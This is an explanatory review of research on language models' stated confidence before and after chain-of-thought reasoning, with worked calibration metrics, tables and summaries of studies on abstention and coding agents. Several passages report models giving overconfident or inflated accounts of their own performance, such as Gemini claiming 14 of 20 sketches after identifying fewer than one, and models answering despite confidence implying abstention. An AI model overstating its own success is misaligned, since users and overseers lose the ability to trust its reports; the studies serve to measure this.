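# Language model confidence stated before and after chain-of-thought reasoning

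## What is being compared and how it is measured

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate how likely its answer is to be correct if asked. The estimate it writes, as a figure ("85%") or a phrase ("highly likely"), is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. Users rely on it to judge how far to trust an answer, and software can use it to decide whether to look something up, call a stronger model or hand the question to a person. Many models now write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before a final answer, and researchers have studied whether stated confidence becomes more accurate after this reasoning. Their results conflict, partly because they have compared different things.

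A researcher who asks a model "Which city was Australia's seat of government before Canberra?" can request its confidence at three points (the percentages here are invented). After seeing only the question, the model states a 70% chance that it will answer correctly. If told to answer immediately, it writes "Sydney" and states 75% confidence in that answer. If allowed to reason first, it writes that the federal parliament opened in Melbourne in 1901 and moved to Canberra in 1927, answers "Melbourne", and states 95% confidence. The last figure is confidence after reasoning, but it is less clear which earlier figure to compare it with.

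### Three meanings of "before"

The 70% is confidence before reasoning in the strict sense, since no answer exists yet. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, obtained such figures from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that shows the question, forbids any attempt to solve it and asks for the likelihood of success on a scale from 0 to 100%. A second prompt has the model solve the problem with a chain of thought. A third shows it the question and its own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. Kale calls the estimate before solving "feeling of knowing" and the one after it "judgement of learning", terms from the psychology of memory. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "prospective judgement" for an assessment made before any attempt at the problem.

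The 70% and the 95% are estimates of different quantities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for the answer, and $c = 1$ if the answer is correct. Then

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

The probability of a correct answer before reasoning averages over all the answers the model might give. If the model would get a question right on six attempts out of ten, the ideal estimate beforehand is 0.6, whichever attempt follows. The probability after reasoning is for one particular attempt, and an ideal estimator should judge that attempt more accurately because it has more information.

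The 75% for "Sydney" also comes before any reasoning, but after the model has given an answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, used this kind of baseline, comparing confidence in an immediate answer with confidence in a reasoned one. They tested seven models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using one prompt that allowed only the letter of the chosen option and another that required at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the letter, rather than by asking the model how sure it was.

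In other work the baseline is a different model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, with non-reasoning models from the same families. Every model was instructed to reason step by step about the problem, then about its confidence, and only then to state a figure. The baseline confidence therefore also follows a chain of thought, though a shorter and plainer one. This kind of comparison can show that one kind of model states better confidence than another, but on its own it cannot show that any one model's confidence improves between reading a question and answering it.

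### When the answer changes as well

In the Australian example, reasoning replaced a wrong answer with a right one and also raised the model's confidence. Across a whole test, an improvement in calibration is easy to misread, because it can come from higher accuracy alone. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, but gets 60% right when it answers at once and 85% right when it reasons. With reasoning, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 5, even though the stated confidence stays the same.

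Fu and colleagues found a case of this. GPT-4o's calibration error (defined below; lower is better) fell from 0.13 with immediate answers to 0.11 with reasoning. But on the questions where GPT-4o chose the same option both times, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.09. The error on such questions rose for all seven models. Reasoning had made GPT-4o more confident than its unchanged answers warranted, and the gain in accuracy on other questions hid this. However, questions whose answers stay the same after reasoning are not a representative sample of the test. All seven models' immediate answers were already better calibrated on that subset than on the whole test.

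To make calibration easier to compare, Yoon and colleagues used factual trivia for two of their datasets, since chain of thought does little for accuracy on such questions. Reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore score about the same, and a difference in calibration is harder to attribute to a difference in skill.

### Chains of thought and the training behind them

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. Ordinary models often do better on problems that need several steps when they are told to think step by step. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, write a chain of thought by default, and a much longer one. According to Yoon and colleagues, they also try alternatives, check provisional answers, backtrack, and use hedges such as "maybe" that are rare in the output of other models. Some models can work either way. Researchers can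 turn off the long reasoning in Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, by starting its response with an empty thinking block, and then compare the same network with and without it. They can also vary a model's reasoning budget, which is set as a number of tokens (words or pieces of words) or as an effort level.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way of training reasoning models. The model produces several complete responses to each problem, called rollouts. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare numbers. In its basic form, the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, and "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*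 that any scoring rule of this kind encourages guessing, because a guess has some chance of being correct. Developers can add rewards for calibration or for declining to answer.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Many studies treat the probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence. This measure needs no extra computation or special prompt, but it can differ from the chance that the answer is right.

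*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) observes that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim. A model may be sure who the first US president was and still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Multiple-choice letters avoid this problem, but when a model reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled which letter it will write. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a small experiment in which models that handle images as well as text reasoned and answered over several rounds, with all their earlier text in view. The probability of the first answer was informative, but after one more round it rose to near certainty with no gain in accuracy. Recovering the uncertainty would require sampling many chains of thought, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* notes, and some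 companies do not release token probabilities at all.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism explains their results. Their finding that reasoning inflates confidence is therefore good evidence about token probabilities after a chain of thought, but weak evidence about the confidence a model would state if asked.

Stated confidence is not always the better measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models answering without a chain of thought, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply than stated confidence did. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Kale asked for a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and forbade any explanation, whereas Yoon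 and colleagues used ten similar bins and required the model to reason about its choice. When Kumaran asked for a number from 0 to 100 on one hard benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers, which leaves almost no variation to analyze.

Estimates of confidence about a question and about an answer both predate reasoning models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) separated the two in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. To measure what they called P(True), the researchers had the model propose an answer, gave that answer back to it with the choice "True" or "False", and recorded the probability of "True". P(IK), short for "I know", concerned the question alone. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output layer to predict the share that were correct. They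 had also considered training the model to write this estimate as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major benefit. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on kinds of task absent from its training. It was the first prominent version of confidence before reasoning, and researchers read it from the network, whereas today's studies mostly ask the model to state its confidence in words.

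Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words after each answer to an arithmetic problem, such as "61%" or "medium". The training label was the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. The model stayed moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic it had not trained on. Kale (2026) remarks in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* that most previous work measured confidence only after the model had produced an answer.

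### Three scores on ten answers

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, among answers that received confidence $q$, a share $q$ is correct, for every value of $q$. Real tests have too few answers to check each value separately, so researchers sort answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

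$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of a bin's answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers and uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
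| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ 0.17.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each figure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

A correct answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors add up to 0.85 for the five answers at 0.9, 0.88 for the three at 0.6, and 0.58 for the two at 0.3. The total is 2.31, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.231. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 regardless of which answers are correct.

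AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the figures and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

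Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the four correct answers at 0.9 ranks above three wrong ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points. The correct answer at 0.6 gets 2 points and the one at 0.3 gets half a point. The total is 16.5 out of 24, or 0.69.

If the model gives the same ten answers but states 0.6 confidence for each, all ten fall into one bin. The ECE is zero because the model's accuracy is also 0.6. The AUROC is 0.5, the score for guessing, because every correct answer is tied with every wrong one. If the model instead stated 0.95 for each correct answer and 0.90 for each wrong one, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the model would be very poorly calibrated.

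| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, as above | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 if correct, 0.90 if wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

(The last row puts everything from 0.9 to 1 in one bin.)

The first two rows have similar Brier scores because the score combines calibration error with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the first model's 0.231, about 0.034 comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the remaining 0.197 from right and wrong answers that share a confidence level. The constant model has no such gaps, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so it scores 0.24. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't prove better calibration, as Terven and colleagues also caution. The score also depends on accuracy. A model that always states its average accuracy $a$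 scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Reasoning that makes a model more accurate can therefore improve its Brier score even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

Training can produce a model very close to the constant model. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before reasoning, using a simplified form of an earlier method, CoCA. On mathematics problems, it had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly and had a Brier score of 0.143, while stating a confidence of 0.828 on every problem would have given a score of 0.142. Judged by ECE alone, it would rank among the best models in the comparison.

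### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses uncertainty, or points out what is missing from the question. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so the paper also checks precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

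A model should abstain from answering a question in two different cases. In the first, the answer is well documented but the model doesn't know it. Terven and colleagues study trivia questions of this sort, which a larger model or a web search might settle. In the second, nobody can answer the question as posed. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is for 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. Their benchmark also covers questions that rest on a false premise, questions whose answer nobody knows, questions with an unclear intent and matters of opinion. Its questions about events after the model's training ended don't fit neatly into either case, because someone who follows the news could answer them but the model could not.

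Confidence in an answer is a natural guide to whether the answer is correct, but a poor guide to whether the question is answerable. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats answerability and confidence as separate functions, since answerability depends only on the question, while confidence depends on both the question and a proposed answer. For example, if a question asks for a dog's dose at 5 mg/kg without giving the dog's weight, a model that silently assumes 10 kg will answer 50 mg. The multiplication is correct, so high confidence in it would not be surprising.

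Even for questions that have answers, good calibration does not settle when to abstain. That depends on what a mistake costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, score a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Answering at confidence $p$ then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\lambda$, which is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

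With no penalty for wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated model should answer even at 5% confidence, but a penalty of 3 raises the threshold for answering to 0.75. In the worked example above, the model with three confidence levels would give only its five answers at 0.9, of which four are right and one is wrong, and score 4 − 3 = +1. The constant model, despite its perfect ECE, would abstain on every question and score 0, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, which is below 0.75.

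A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues told models in the prompt that they would be penalized by up to 100, and found that the models still answered almost every question, even when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the researchers then applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence themselves. Scores improved for all ten models, with GPT-5-mini's penalty-scaled average rising from −0.54 to −0.09, but all ten stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated on this test, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models don't act on their stated confidence than that this confidence would be a good guide if they did.

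Kumaran found a closer link using a different procedure. Models first answered and stated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, and models abstained between 6% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The link may be closer because the models made a separate decision with a finished answer in view, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

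## The same model asked before and after it answers

In the strictest comparison, the same model states its confidence twice on each question, once after seeing only the question and once after seeing its finished answer too. We can use probability theory to calculate how much a perfect estimator would improve between the two estimates, and use that improvement as a standard for judging real models.

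### What a perfect estimator gains

In the notation introduced earlier, the first probability is $p_Q = P(c=1 \mid x)$ and the second is $p_A = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$. For a given question, the average of $p_A$ over all the attempts a model might make equals $p_Q$. If an estimator's confidence could be expected to rise after answering, its first estimate should already have been higher. A perfect estimator's confidence therefore rises on some attempts and falls on others, while its average over a large test stays the same.

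Its Brier score still improves. To see by how much, split the error of the first estimate in two: $p_Q - c = (p_Q - p_A) + (p_A - c)$. Squaring this produces a cross term, but the cross term averages to zero, because $c$ averages $p_A$ among attempts with the same reasoning and answer. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_Q-c)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_A-c)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_A-p_Q)^2\bigr].$$

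The right-hand side is the variance of the later estimate around the earlier one, and the expected Brier score falls by this amount. If the reasoning and the answer carry no information about correctness, the variance is zero and the expected score does not change.

Suppose a model gets each question in a set right on 60% of attempts. Before the model answers, the ideal estimate is 0.6 for every question. Suppose also that half of its finished solutions are of a kind that is correct 90% of the time, half are of a kind that is correct 30% of the time, and the estimator can tell the two kinds apart. After the model answers, the estimator gives 0.9 to 500 out of 1,000 attempts, of which 450 are correct, and 0.3 to the other 500, of which 150 are correct.

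The ECE is zero both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, every attempt has a confidence of 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After reasoning, half the attempts have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.3, so the Brier score is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The drop of 0.09 equals the variance of the confidence after reasoning, since every estimate moved by 0.3 and 0.3² = 0.09. AUROC is 0.5 before reasoning because every attempt has the same confidence. After reasoning, 75% of the correct answers have 0.9 and 87.5% of the wrong ones have 0.3. A random correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.66, and the same confidence with probability 0.31. Counting ties as one half gives an AUROC of 0.81.

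In theory, confidence stated after answering should separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated before, or at least no worse. Calibration need not improve, because an ideal model is already perfectly calibrated before it answers. A real model whose first estimates are too high may correct them after answering or raise them further.

The AUROC is 0.5 beforehand only because the questions are equally hard. If the model solved half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30%, an estimator could state 0.9 and 0.3 from the questions alone and reach an AUROC of 0.81. An estimator can raise its AUROC over a whole test by spotting hard questions or by spotting failed attempts, and only spotting failed attempts requires seeing an attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates these abilities for agents,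 which are models that use tools to work through a task, by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.79 on coding tasks from the problem statement alone. The studies below don't separate the two abilities, so a modest rise in their AUROC could hide a larger improvement at spotting failed attempts.

### Kale's measurements on seven models

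The broadest paired test so far, published by Kale in July 2026, covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Kale used 1,800 questions in each of three domains, drawn from nine datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA for factual recall; RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA for logic; and GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH for mathematics.

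The first prompt instructs the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the ways it could fail, and then to output only a percentage. The open models had 32 tokens for this, too few to work out most of the problems. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, similarly set the reasoning budget to zero in their single-step coding experiments, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden chain of thought before giving an estimate that was meant to come first.

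Kale ran every model at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token, so each model gives essentially one answer per question. The gain from answering then comes mostly from working through the question. The equation above still applies if $p_Q$ stands for the best estimate available without that work.

| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
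|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models (average) | Factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
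| | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Counting each open model separately, there are 21 pairs of model and domain. AUROC rose in 20 of them, and ECE fell in 19, stayed level in one and rose in one. Most of the changes are small, often no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The result is credible because nearly all the changes go in the same direction, though the pairs share questions and prompts and so aren't independent. Claude's gain on mathematics is by far the largest. Its confidence before solving the problems was no better than chance at separating those it would get right from those it would get wrong, but afterwards its AUROC was 0.79. The open models' AUROC averaged only about 0.6 after answering.

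Kale reports balancing the samples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, which can distort the ECE figures. A model that normally solves 90% of simple word problems, and states 90% confidence, will look overconfident on a sample with many of its successes removed. The comparison between before and after is fairer than the absolute levels because both estimates use the same sample.

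The exception is Claude on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 after it had answered, while ECE improved. In a second paper, from October 2026, Kale reports the same fall in AUROC but worse calibration, with ECE rising from 0.34 to 0.47 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.46. The two papers are not independent. They name different datasets, yet 22 of their 24 ECE and AUROC figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude agree to two decimal places. The other two are ECEs on logic. Claude's ECE after answering is 0.27 in the July paper and 0.47 in the October paper, and GPT-5.4's before answering is 0.38 in July and 0.48 in October.

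The October figure for Claude is more plausible. The unpredictability of outcomes can contribute at most 0.25 to a Brier score, so a score of 0.46 requires severe miscalibration, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 0.27. Kale takes the result as a sign that writing out reasoning can create false certainty. The cause could instead be the October paper's 450-token output limit, which may have cut off long solutions to logic puzzles before they reached an answer. These experiments used fairly short chains of thought, so they don't show what thousands of tokens of reasoning would do.

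The October paper also includes a set of local questions on which answering helped more than it did on English trivia. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. On these, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.42 before answering to 0.29 afterwards, and Claude's fell from 0.38 to 0.26, while neither changed by more than 0.01 on English trivia. AUROC also rose, but only to about 0.6. Perhaps trying to answer exposes ignorance that the question alone doesn't reveal, though the local questions differ from the English ones in several ways.

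Annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from the main tests by type of error. Where the models had invented a fact or misused a theorem, their average confidence fell only from 0.84 before answering to 0.76 after. They still rated these answers as about three times as likely to be right as wrong.

### Reading later confidence from earlier activations

A model's stated confidence could understate what it gains by answering if its activations carry information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. In the July paper, Kale tested this on the open models with probes, which were logistic regressions trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. One set of probes used activations at the last token of the prompt that asked for confidence before the model answered, and a second set used activations from the prompt that came after the answer.

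Both sets of probes did better than stated confidence. AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.11 before answering and by 0.07 to 0.15 afterwards, depending on the domain. ECE was also lower, by as much as 0.20 on logic, but that is less surprising. The probes were trained on about a thousand labeled answers from the same domain, so their estimates reflected roughly how often the model was right, whereas the model stated its confidence without such feedback.

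The later probes beat the earlier ones in all three domains, as theory predicts. (A model may compute some of this information before anyone asks for it: *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traces stated confidence to activations that form around the answer.) But waiting for an answer is expensive. By Kale's estimate, confidence after answering costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as confidence beforehand. Kale therefore trained a predictor to forecast the later probe's output from the earlier activations, a method the paper calls future confidence distillation:

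1. Train a probe on activations recorded after the answer, using correctness as the label.
2. Run that probe on the training questions and keep the probability it gives for each.
3. Fit a ridge regression, a simple linear model, that predicts those probabilities from activations recorded before the answer.

In use, the predictor needs only the question. Its AUROC fell between those of the two probes in every domain.

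| Domain | Probe before answering | Forecast of later probe | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Based on these averages, the forecast closes 58% of the gap on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, possibly because those figures are averages of each model's ratio.

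A predictor limited to the earlier activations can't recover information from an answer that doesn't exist yet. At best it can learn the average of the later estimates, which by the argument above is the probability of success given those activations. A probe trained directly on correctness estimates the same probability. The forecast probably gets closer to it because its training targets are less noisy. A target of 0.7 gives the regression more information than a label of 0 or 1. If so, the result shows that the first probe left information in the question's activations unused, not that a model can foresee which of its attempts will fail.

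Kale also reports that the method needs little data. With 25 training examples, the forecast had an average ECE of 0.26, against 0.30 for a probe trained on correctness with the same number. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.19 and 0.23. However, the probe that supplied the targets had been trained on the full set of labels, so even the 25-example forecast depended on many more labeled examples than that.

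The predictors carried over to new datasets within the same domain, with ECE averaging 0.27 for the forecast and 0.31 for the ordinary probe when each had 500 training examples. They failed across domains, for instance from factual recall to mathematics, where the ECE of both methods ranged from about 0.55 to 0.63, far worse than simply asking the models.

### Certainty along a partial solution

An experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's confidence at successive points in its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers then showed it increasingly long opening portions of each solution and asked each time, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" They measured the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

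As the model saw more of its reasoning, its score moved toward 1 on problems where it finally chose "Yes" and toward 0 where it finally chose "No". The reported AUROC also rose, but it measures how well the score at each point predicts the model's own final answer, not whether the solution was correct. This AUROC would rise even if confidence drifted at random, because a score taken near the end resembles the final one. The experiment is good evidence that the model becomes more certain as it reads its own reasoning. Showing that it becomes more accurate would require checking the scores at each point against the correct solutions.

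### Feeling of knowing in people

The psychologist Joseph Hart studied the feeling of knowing in experiments published in 1965. When people couldn't recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, he asked whether they felt they would recognize it, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions whose answers they had felt they would recognize than on the others. The psychologist Asher Koriat later argued that people infer this feeling from cues, such as how much comes to mind and how easily, rather than reading it directly from memory. Fu, Wu and colleagues take his account as their starting point.

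The parallel with language models is loose because Hart's participants had already tried and failed to recall the answer, while Kale's prompt stops the model from trying. Kale's other borrowed term, "judgment of learning", fits less well. In psychology, it means a prediction made while studying, such as a student's estimate of the chance of remembering a word pair tomorrow. Kale uses it for confidence in an answer already given, which psychologists call a retrospective confidence judgment.

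People often judge their performance more accurately after a task than before it, since doing the task provides cues that its description doesn't. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots benefit in the same way. In three of their studies, people and chatbots did a few practice items with feedback, predicted how many items they would get right in the main round, completed that round without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. They identified quick sketches in one study, answered obscure trivia in another, and in the third answered questions about an unnamed university whose answers weren't online. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true number of correct answers, before and after the round.

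| | 20 sketches | 22 trivia questions | 30 university questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The chatbots' estimates of their own scores were significantly less accurate after the round in six of ten comparisons, more accurate in three and barely changed in one. People's estimates clearly improved on the sketches and perhaps on the university questions. In the most striking case, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then claimed 14. A perfect estimator's average estimate would not rise after the round.

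The practice round may have favored the earlier estimates, because the chatbots made them soon after getting feedback. The versions tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. A single estimate for a whole round mainly tests the general level of confidence. It can't show whether a model can identify which of its answers were wrong, which is the ability that answering should improve in theory.

### When confidence is lower before answering

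Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found an advantage for earlier estimates. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions in batches of ten. In one condition, the model answered the batch and estimated how many of its answers were correct. In the other, it estimated from the questions alone how many it could answer, and gave its answers separately. Neither request mentions reasoning, so the comparison mainly concerns the effect of answering.

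On GPQA, a benchmark of expert-written questions, confidence estimates were better calibrated before the model answered than after in all nine combinations of model and subject. Averaged over physics, chemistry and biology, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 before and 0.39 after for Llama, 0.16 and 0.50 for Claude, and 0.16 and 0.28 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer keeps models from assessing it properly, so they default to a standard high figure.

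Most of Llama's and Claude's improvement in ECE seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that they were less confident overall before answering. Lower confidence improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On high-school and college biology, where the models were right about 90% of the time, the estimates from the questions alone were worse calibrated in five of six cases. Llama's and Claude's estimates also stayed fairly flat whatever their accuracy, and only GPT-4o's followed difficulty noticeably better when it hadn't yet answered. This comparison uses ECE, so it doesn't conflict with Kale's finding that AUROC usually rises after answering.

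### Coding agents

Evidence from longer tasks is harder to reconcile with the theory. Barkan and colleagues had five OpenAI and five Claude models repair real software in 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and asked for the probability of success after every tool call and again after the model had submitted its work. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. (The first call isn't quite "before", but it comes early in a task that can take dozens.)

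All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting point. Barkan and colleagues explain that the models quickly gained confidence on tasks where they would succeed, which separated successes from failures, but confidence on the failing tasks slowly caught up. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when asked to reflect on the finished submission.

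Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a slight advantage for the earlier estimate. They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, of which the models solved between 22% and 35%. A separate agent built on the same model made each estimate, either by exploring the code before any repair or by reviewing the proposed change afterwards. AUROC fell from 0.62 before to 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically significant, and with so few tasks the true difference could favor either estimate. The reviewing agent saw only the finished change, not the reasoning behind it.

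In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After it saw a tidy change that seemed to handle everything, its estimate was 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. If they are right, the way the model reads the answer makes the later estimate less accurate, even though the answer contains useful information.

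They tested this by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Confidence fell for all three models, which improved calibration, but confidence can fall without the agent learning anything about a particular change. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost equally on successful changes (0.11) and failed ones (0.12), and its AUROC didn't improve. Rescaling its ordinary estimates calibrated them far better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. Claude's confidence fell by 0.08 on successful changes and 0.16 on failed ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, the same as for the estimate made before the work began. Gemini showed a similar pattern. Neither result is statistically significant on its own, but both are what we would expect if models can find the extra information in an answer but usually don't look for it.

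## Reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts

Much of the evidence on chains of thought longer than those in Kale's experiments comes from comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same family and size. In these comparisons, both models state their confidence after answering.

### Six reasoning models on six datasets

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ share one non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-Instruct. GLM-Z1's counterpart is GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep's is EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. Qwen3's thinking mode is compared with the same model with thinking turned off.

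Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are hard multiple-choice tests.

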